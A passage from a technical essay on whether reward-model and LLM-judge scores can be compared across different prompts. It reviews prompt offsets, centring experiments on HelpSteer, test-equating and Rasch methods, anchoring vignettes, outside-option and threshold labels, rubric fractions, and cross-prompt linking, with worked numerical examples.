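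Their training experiment provides more independent support. They had a language model rewrite a prompt whenever either of its two responses scored below a fixed reward, and then generated new responses. Human evaluators judged that 88.4 per cent of the rewritten prompts kept the original intent. Training on the new data raised the MT-Bench win rate of the eight-billion-parameter model from 39.7 to 47.8 per cent. The prompts with low rewards were therefore worth rewriting, although rewriting might have helped other prompts too.

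### The part that depends on the prompt alone

We can isolate any constant that a prompt adds to every response's score by keeping the response fixed and changing the prompt. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski paired every HelpSteer2 prompt with the same bland reply, which thanked the user and promised to help. If this constant accounted for most of a prompt's average reward, the bland reply's score should predict that average well. The correlation between the two ranged from −0.30 to 0.40 across the six reward models. Most of the variation between prompts therefore seems to come from the responses or from how well they fit the prompt, though a bland reply is unlike most of the responses that reward models are trained on.

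Paraphrasing a prompt should not change a response's reward. Scoring the original responses under three paraphrases of each prompt, written by a language model, changed their rewards by 0.12 to 0.23 standard deviations on average. This is small compared with the differences between typical responses, but enough to move a response across a filter's cutoff if it was already close.

Some changes to a prompt's wording shift scores in a consistent direction. In the work by Demir and colleagues described earlier, Skywork-Reward-V2 scored the same response higher under white and male prompts. The gap was larger when the language model had originally written the response for the white or male prompt. A pure offset would be the same for every response, so the distortion must partly be an interaction between prompt and response, which subtracting a constant can't remove.

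Skywork-Reward-V2 also lost the most from centring on HelpSteer. Its offsets reflect both quality and an arbitrary reaction to demographic words. A filter using its scores could select better responses overall but still keep too few of those written for women or Black users.

Other researchers have tried to remove the prompt's own contribution to the score. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski report that in 2025 Chaojie Wang and colleagues learned an offset for prompt templates during reinforcement learning and subtracted it before updating the language model. This doesn't conflict with the harm centring did to data selection, because a filter needs any information the offsets contain about quality, while single-turn training loses little without them.

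In 2025, Liyuan Mao and colleagues also proposed a way to split rewards into components. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski group this work with tests that measure how reward gaps change when a response is paired with the wrong prompt. Such tests show whether a model has learned to match responses to prompts, but they can't measure an offset, because it cancels in every gap.

### Agreement overall, weak choices within prompts

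The overall correlation between a judge's scores and reference scores can come partly from differences in average score between prompts. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) examined this with 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts and four responses to each. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, scored every response from 0 to 100. Its scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference scores included in the data, but at only 0.27 among responses to the same prompt.

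The overall correlation is a weighted sum of two correlations, one between the prompts' average scores and one between the deviations from those averages. Between-prompt differences made up 74 per cent of the variance in GPT-5's scores and 81 per cent in the reference scores, which gives:

0.47 ≈ (correlation of prompt averages) × √(0.74 × 0.81) + 0.27 × √(0.26 × 0.19)

The second term is about 0.06. The remaining 0.41, or seven eighths of the total, comes from agreement about which prompts had good responses. That agreement does not help to choose the best of four responses to one prompt. GPT-5's choices improved on random choice by only 21 per cent as much as perfect choices would have.

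GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, so it tied two thirds of the pairs of responses to the same prompt. When Landesberg had it compare two responses directly, it achieved 61 per cent of the possible improvement, against 21 per cent when its separate scores decided the same pairs. Much of the weakness therefore came from the coarse scores. A later model, GPT-5.2, did better even when it scored responses separately, with a correlation of 0.87 overall and 0.70 within prompts. All five judges in a smaller comparison had a lower correlation within prompts than overall.

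The HelpSteer results show the opposite risk. Of the nine models, the one with the highest same-prompt accuracy on RewardBench selected responses whose average rating was 0.04 to 0.09 points below that of the best selection. A developer who wants to both filter data and choose between responses has to test both abilities, because a good result on one doesn't guarantee a good result on the other.

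Reward models don't necessarily exaggerate differences between prompts. GPT-5's between-prompt share was slightly below that of the reference scores. But Landesberg calls the reference scores only proxies for true quality, so they may not show how large the differences really are.

### Ratings as the answer key

The HelpSteer tests treat pooled human ratings as the truth, although those ratings may not be comparable across prompts. If raters hold medical answers to a stricter standard than poems, a reward model that copied this bias would select responses with higher ratings and so score better on the tests. The training experiment is especially vulnerable to this problem, because its models were trained on average ratings from some HelpSteer prompts and then tested against ratings from other HelpSteer prompts.

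A reward model would benefit only from faults in the ratings that it can learn to predict. If one strict person happened to rate all the responses to a prompt, the average rating would be too low, but a model that had never seen those ratings couldn't predict this, so random strictness only makes the answer key noisier. The danger is rating habits that go with a recognisable kind of prompt, such as category-bound judgment or a failure to allow for difficulty, because a network can learn them.

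Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested how well the average reward for half of a prompt's responses predicts the average human rating of the other half. On HelpSteer, the correlations were 0.22 to 0.31, not far below the 0.38 between the human ratings of the two halves. On replies to Reddit posts, with votes in place of ratings, the models' correlations were only 0.00 to 0.09, although votes on the two halves correlated at 0.54. Votes depend partly on how many people see a post, so the same rewards can look informative or useless depending on whether they are compared with ratings or votes.

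Tests without human ratings partly avoid this problem. The researchers repeated the centring experiment on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that software can check, such as a limit on the number of words. They pooled six responses to each of 541 prompts and measured the share of selected responses that followed their instructions. Centring lowered this share by 6 to 11 percentage points for all six reward models. In this test, the offsets therefore contained information about success that did not come from raters' habits.

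Centring clearly lowered the scores for four of the six models on summaries of news articles, which the researchers scored by the facts they included. The change for the other two models could have been due to chance.

These checks support level comparability in a narrow sense. Software can establish that one response obeyed its word limit and another didn't, which is a judgment of acceptability. But neither software nor a count of facts can determine whether a good poem is better than a good explanation of drug doses. Testing that kind of comparison would require judgments from people who had seen both responses side by side, and none of these tests used such judgments.

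## How can scores from different prompts be tied together?

One way to link scores from different prompts is to compare the responses directly. Exam boards and survey researchers have developed other methods, because they have to compare scores from different tests and from people who use a scale differently. Since 2025, researchers have added methods designed for reward models.

### Questions that two tests share

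Suppose one group of students averages 62 marks on test A and another averages 50 on test B. Test B may be harder, or its students may be weaker. A report from the US National Academies describes a common remedy, which is to give both groups a third test, C, as an anchor. Say the first group averages 14 on C and the second 12. If a mark on C is worth three marks on the longer tests, A and B, then weaker students account for 6 marks of the 12-mark gap. The other 6 are due to test B being harder, so the examiner adds 6 to every score on test B.

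This simple version corrects only the level, but examiners can also correct the unit by matching the spread of the scores. Either way, they assume that the shared test accounts for all the difference in ability between the groups, as the *equate Package Vignette*, a guide to equating software, explains. The National Academies report adds that the shared test must have the same content as the tests it links.

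Researchers can detect a bad link by checking whether different shared questions imply different corrections. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) compared two scales for hate speech, one based on ratings by people and the other on ratings by nine language models. Both used the same ten questions about each comment. The researchers linked the scales by making the question about sentiment equally hard on both. The questions about respect, attacks and insults then had similar spacing on the two scales, but those about dehumanisation, violence and genocide were much further apart on the language models' scale. Linking through the violence question would therefore have given a different correction. The two scales still ordered the comments similarly, with a correlation of 0.92.

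Scores from two tests can be linked through questions that appear on both. Cambridge Assessment's *The biggest equating study in the world ever* simulated pairs of tests with 18 to 40 per cent of their questions in common. Two prompts usually have no equivalent, because the shared item would have to be a response that answers both. A lentil soup recipe, for example, becomes a different and bad response when it is placed under a request for an email to a landlord. The link can instead be a person who rates responses to both prompts, which assumes that the rater's standard stays the same, or a language model that answers both, which assumes that the model is equally good at both tasks.

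### Raters as the link

Exam researchers often correct for strict and lenient markers with the many-facet Rasch model. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, applied it to ratings of news summaries, most of them written by language models. For summary n, criterion i, rater j and score k, the model assumes:

log[P(score k) / P(score k − 1)] = θ_n − δ_i − ρ_j − τ_jk

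Here θ is the summary's quality, δ is how hard it is to score well on the criterion, ρ is the rater's severity, and τ is the rater's threshold for moving up from one score to the next. Suppose θ is 1, δ is 0.2 and τ is 0.3. A rater with a severity of 0.5 is equally likely to give the higher or the lower of two neighbouring scores. A rater with a severity of −0.5 is 2.7 times as likely to give the higher score as the lower one. So the same score is evidence of higher quality when it comes from the stricter rater.

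The severity term corrects for how harsh or lenient each rater is, and the thresholds account for raters who avoid the ends of the scale. Both corrections require some overlap between raters, as with Ana and Ben. In this dataset, 15 raters scored summaries of 639 articles. T5 had the highest raw average of the language models. After the adjustment, two models trained on human feedback overtook both T5 and the summaries written by people.

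Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish could not estimate a version of the model with a term for the system that wrote each summary, probably because only one system wrote each summary. Adding 5 to a system's term and subtracting 5 from the quality of all its summaries would leave every predicted rating the same. They instead fitted the model separately for each system, so the new ranking assumes that the separate fits share a zero point.

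Adding a term for the prompt would create the same problem, because each response answers only one prompt. Without that term, the model can compare responses to different prompts, but only by assuming that each rater is equally strict on every prompt. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) warns that constant rater severity may be unrealistic.

To check the assumption, a developer could estimate each rater's severity separately for poems and medical answers. This would reveal raters who become stricter on medical answers than their colleagues do. But if all the raters became stricter by the same amount, the model couldn't detect it, because giving every medical answer a lower θ would fit the ratings just as well.

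Agreement between raters doesn't show that a scale works either. The nine language models that Sachdeva and Boudol used as raters agreed well on the violence question (0.76, where 1 is perfect), yet the thresholds between its five answers were out of order. The threshold for "strongly agree" should be higher than the one for "agree".

### Sample cases that everyone rates

Survey researchers have a similar problem when people rate themselves, because two people who call their eyesight "good" may have very different vision. In 2004, the political scientist Gary King and colleagues introduced anchoring vignettes, short descriptions of invented people. Respondents rate themselves and then the people in the vignettes, and the researcher uses the second set of ratings to interpret the first.

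The same method could work with raters of responses. Suppose two raters score the same two sample answers about painkillers. One gives them 1 and 3, and the other gives them 2 and 4. If the first rater then gives a new answer 2 and the second gives a different answer 3, both new answers fall between the samples and are treated as equal. Two samples create five possible positions, since an answer can also tie with either sample or fall outside them. This corrects for differences in the raters' levels, but it doesn't supply a unit, because a position between two samples doesn't show how far the answer is from either.

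*Anchoring Vignettes* (2009), a guide to the method, gives two requirements. Response consistency means that people use the scale in the same way for the vignettes as for themselves. Vignette equivalence means that everyone understands a vignette as describing the same level, on average. In one study, Slovakian respondents saw better than Chinese respondents on an eye chart but rated their own eyesight lower, and using the vignettes to adjust the ratings corrected the order.

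If many raters put the samples in an unexpected order, the raters probably understand them differently. A failure of response consistency is harder to detect without an outside measure such as the eye chart, though *Slipping anchor* proposes tests of both requirements. The 2009 guide advises researchers to shuffle the vignettes, because people who see them in order may give each one its own point on the scale.

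According to the guide, vignettes can also connect two different questions on the same subject. To connect medical answers with poems, however, a developer would need a sample medical answer and a sample poem of equal quality. Choosing them requires comparing quality across the two kinds of prompt, which is the problem the vignettes were meant to solve. Vignettes are therefore better suited to separating strict raters from lenient ones than to linking different kinds of prompt.

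### Letting annotators reject every response

Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, add an outside option to the usual comparison, so that annotators can reject all the responses to a prompt. The chance that they choose response i is:

P(choose y_i) = exp(R(x, y_i)) / (1 + Σ_j exp(R(x, y_j)))

The 1 represents rejecting both responses, which has a reward of zero. Each R is the response's quality minus C(x), the bar for that prompt. If two responses have rewards of 1 and −1, annotators choose the first 67 per cent of the time, the second 9 per cent and neither 24 per cent. Adding 5 to both rewards would cut rejections to 0.2 per cent, so an offset shared by a prompt's responses no longer cancels out.

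This puts the bar at zero on every prompt, as an acceptance threshold requires, but it doesn't make levels comparable in general. Rho and Lee expect annotators to set a higher bar for a factual question than for a creative request, and they never estimate C(x) separately. A reward of 1 on both prompts means that each response clears its own prompt's bar by the same margin, relative to the noise in people's choices.

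The method assumes that an annotator's bar for accepting a response doesn't depend on which other responses they see. A response with a reward of 1 should be accepted rather than rejected at odds of 2.7 to 1, whether it appears alone or beside a terrible response. If annotators accept it more often beside a terrible response, they are judging it relative to the other response.

Rho and Lee tested the method with simulated annotators. A small language model continued film reviews, and a program that detects sentiment supplied the labels, with positive continuations counting as acceptable. The bar was the same for every prompt, so the experiment couldn't show whether the method handles bars that differ. Three of the procedures they compared generated up to 32 responses per prompt:

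| Procedure | Unacceptable responses passed | Acceptable responses turned away |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 32, threshold at zero | 210 | 74 |
| Up to two batches of 16, threshold at zero | 225 | 73 |
| Up to two batches of 16, raised threshold | 63 | 548 |

The raised threshold let through 70 per cent fewer unacceptable responses than the first procedure, and the average reward fell only from 0.486 to 0.466. But it rejected over seven times as many acceptable responses. All three procedures used a reward model trained with the outside option, so the improvement came from raising the threshold, and the experiment doesn't show how much the outside option itself helps.

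Developers who collect such labels must also keep the rejections in their natural proportion. Discarding half of the rejections would add ln 2, or about 0.7, to every reward, and discarding them on only some prompts would create a new prompt offset. Annotators for HelpSteer2-Preference could already mark both responses as invalid, but Rho and Lee note that its creators left those pairs out.

### Two thresholds for every response

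Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, use two fixed thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂, which might separate bad from passable and passable from good. They assume that judgments of a response's quality follow a normal distribution with mean r and standard deviation s. Let q₁ and q₂ be the shares of judgments that put the response above each threshold, and let z₁ and z₂ be the matching points on the standard normal curve. Then:

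s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and r = τ₁ + s · z₁

Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1. If 84 per cent of judgments put a recipe above the first and 50 per cent put it above the second, z₁ is 1 and z₂ is 0, so the recipe has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. If the shares for an email are 69 and 50 per cent, its mean is also 1 but its standard deviation is 2. People rate the two the same on average but disagree more about the email. Choices between responses to the same prompt can't separate disagreement from a small difference in quality this way.

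The calculation applies to each response separately, so it determines both level and unit, provided that raters use the same thresholds for every prompt. If they demand more before calling medical advice "good", its rewards will be too low. A third threshold would test the assumption of a normal curve. At a threshold of 2, the recipe should pass in 16 per cent of judgments and the email in 31 per cent. If the observed rates differ, the normal curve is wrong. Even if they match, raters may still mean different things by "good" for recipes and emails.

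Fang and colleagues took their threshold labels from model scores rather than from people. A Skywork reward model or one of two DeepSeek language models scored the responses, and the thresholds were the 25th and 75th percentiles of those scores across all prompts. This procedure assumed that the scorer's scale was the same for every prompt, so the new reward model could learn any arbitrary offsets between prompts in the scorer's ratings.

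The labels did improve same-prompt accuracy. A three-billion-parameter model trained on MultiPref reached 78 to 82 per cent accuracy on RewardBench with the thresholds, compared with 73 per cent for the same kind of model without them and 72 per cent for Bradley–Terry. But the Skywork scorer reached 93 per cent, so the new models may have improved simply because they learned from a more accurate scorer. RewardBench also can't be used to test whether the scale is consistent across prompts.

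### What does 70 per cent of a rubric mean?

A developer can also write a separate marking scheme, or rubric, for each prompt. Weng and colleagues had one language model write weighted criteria and another judge whether a response met each one (v = 1), partly met it (½) or failed it (0). With weights w, the rubric score is the fraction of the available points that the response earns:

rubric score = Σ w_i v_i / Σ w_i

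Every prompt's scores now run from 0 to 1, but this doesn't make them comparable. The rubric for the question about painkillers might give 3 points for saying that most adults can take both, 4 for the daily limits and 3 for the warning about cold remedies. The rubric for the retirement poem might give 3 points for mentioning the sea, 4 for suiting the colleague and 3 for a joke. A response that only lacks the warning and a poem that only lacks the joke would both score 0.7, even though leaving out the warning could lead to an accidental overdose and leaving out the joke would just make the card duller.

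Those two omissions differ in worth, but the fraction of points earned can also mislead about fit. If the author of the medical rubric adds 10 easy points for writing politely in English, the same response scores 17 out of 20, or 85 per cent, although its quality hasn't changed. So the wording of the criteria can change a prompt's level, and their weights can change its unit.

Weng and colleagues' full reward also has different components for different prompts. It always combines the rubric score with an overall mark. If software can check some of a prompt's requirements, such as a word limit, the reward also includes the share of those checks that the response passes. With equal weights, a response that scores 0.6 on both the rubric and the overall mark gets 0.6 if the prompt has no such requirements, but 0.73 if the prompt sets a word limit and the response obeys it.

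This is harmless when choosing among responses to one prompt, the only case in which Weng and colleagues claim that scores are comparable. To support a broader claim, a developer could have two people independently write rubrics for the same prompt and check whether the fractions agree. The developer could also show annotators two responses to different prompts, each scored at 70 per cent, and ask which better fits its prompt. If the fraction measures fit on a common scale, their choices should split about evenly.

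### Linking three prompts

Cross-prompt choices can measure the offsets that these methods don't determine. Suppose same-prompt choices gave the two recipes scores of 0 and 1, the two emails 0 and 2, and two explanations of why the sky is blue 0 and 1.5. Each prompt still has its own unknown offset. We set the recipes' offset to zero and call the emails' offset b_E and the explanations' offset b_S.

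Four hundred annotators compare the worse email with the better recipe, and 62 per cent choose the email. Another four hundred compare the better explanation with the worse email, and 45 per cent choose the explanation. The Bradley–Terry formula gives:

(0 + b_E) − 1 = ln(0.62/0.38) = 0.49, so b_E = 1.49

(1.5 + b_S) − 1.49 = ln(0.45/0.55) = −0.20, so b_S = −0.21

| Prompt | Worse response | Better response |
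|---|---|---|
| Recipe | 0 | 1 |
| Email | 1.49 | 3.49 |
| Explanation | −0.21 | 1.29 |

Two links are just enough to determine two offsets, so it takes a third to reveal a mistake. The first two links put the better explanation 0.29 above the better recipe, so about 57 per cent of annotators should prefer the explanation. A result of 55 per cent would be well within sampling error, but 40 per cent would contradict the first two links by 0.69, or about four standard errors. Software could still find the best-fitting offsets by spreading the error over the three links, but that wouldn't resolve the conflict.

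The unit also needs checking, because a difference of 1 may not mean the same thing in same-prompt and cross-prompt choices. If it does, 82 per cent of annotators should choose the worse email over the worse recipe. If only 70 per cent do, the two recipes are 0.36 apart in cross-prompt choices but 1 apart in same-prompt choices. This suggests that annotators are less sensitive to differences in quality when the prompts differ. Correcting for this would put the worse email about 1.4 above the better recipe instead of 0.49.

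Even with four hundred annotators, each link has a standard error of about 0.1, and the errors accumulate. The offset between two prompts joined by a chain of 100 links would have a standard error of about 1, as large as the gap between the recipes. Linking every prompt to the same central prompt is safer, because any two prompts are then at most two links apart. If the central prompt had a few responses of different quality, annotators could compare each new response with one of similar quality.

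As with exam scripts, these checks can't detect a bias that all the annotators share, such as a bonus for emails about housing.

### The same problem in essay marking

*Increasing the Generalizability of Similarity-Based Essay Scoring Through Cross-Prompt Training* (Bexte, Ding and Horbach, 2025) uses two collections of school essays. In PERSUADE, people scored essays on 15 prompts from 1 to 6, using two versions of one rubric. In ASAP, the eight prompts have different scales, from 0–3 to 0–60. To train one program on several prompts, the researchers converted every scale to run from 0 to 1, so 2 out of 3 counted the same as 40 out of 60. Like a rubric fraction, this conversion aligns the ends of the scales but doesn't show that the two essays are equally good.

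Programs trained on one prompt did much worse on others. On a measure where 1 is perfect agreement with the human scores, the average fell from 0.77 on the training prompt to 0.44 on other prompts in ASAP, and from 0.75 to 0.60 in PERSUADE. PERSUADE's common rubric may explain its smaller drop, although the collections differ in other ways. Within PERSUADE, programs trained on essays written without a source text averaged 0.69 on other such prompts, but 0.53 on prompts that required students to use a text.

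The program estimates how much better or worse an essay is than a reference essay with a known score. Bexte and colleagues trained some versions on pairs of essays about the same prompt and others on pairs about different prompts. When the training data included several prompts, cross-prompt pairs worked better for both familiar and new prompts. In the most extreme case, they raised agreement on new prompts from 0.26 to 0.55. A probable reason is that the program can't rely on words such as "Mars" and "aliens" when only one of the two essays is about Mars, so it has to learn more general signs of good writing.

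But no grader compared the two essays in a pair. The researchers simply subtracted one essay's score from the other's. As in the HelpSteer experiments, any difference in strictness between prompts affected both the training data and the scores used for testing. The gains therefore show that signs of good writing carry over between prompts, but they are not evidence that graders applied one standard.

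### Choosing a method

The outside option is the most direct way to set an acceptance threshold, because annotators use it to judge whether an answer is acceptable. The developer still has to choose annotators who can recognise an unacceptable answer. For example, someone who doesn't know the safe dose of a drug can't judge whether medical advice about that dose is acceptable.

A filter that keeps the best responses across all prompts needs scores that are comparable across prompts. If it uses absolute ratings, overlapping raters and shared sample responses can remove much of the difference between strict and lenient raters. Repeated comparisons between responses to different prompts can then be used to estimate the remaining offsets, provided that annotators know whether to judge how well a response fits its prompt or how valuable it is overall, and that additional comparisons between prompts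 confirm the estimates. Subtracting each prompt's average reward is not a substitute, because it made the selected responses worse in the HelpSteer experiments.

Single-turn training doesn't require scores from different prompts to share a common level, so paying annotators to measure the offsets between prompts would bring little benefit. The fraction of a rubric that a response satisfies is a reasonable reward if the developer accepts the weight that each rubric gives to its prompt. A developer who wants larger improvements to count for more needs a common unit. Stated prices can provide one, and so can threshold labels from people if "good" means the same across the prompts. For training on conversations, a single reward for the whole exchange avoids comparing one follow-up prompt with another.

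Developers should avoid cross-prompt claims when the links contradict each other, or when competent responses to very different prompts are close in quality. A filter can instead keep the best two responses to every prompt. If some kinds of prompt deserve more of the training data, the developer can decide how many medical answers and how many poems to keep, then rank each kind separately. This still requires one common scale for the medical answers and one for the poems, but nobody has to compare a poem with a medical answer.
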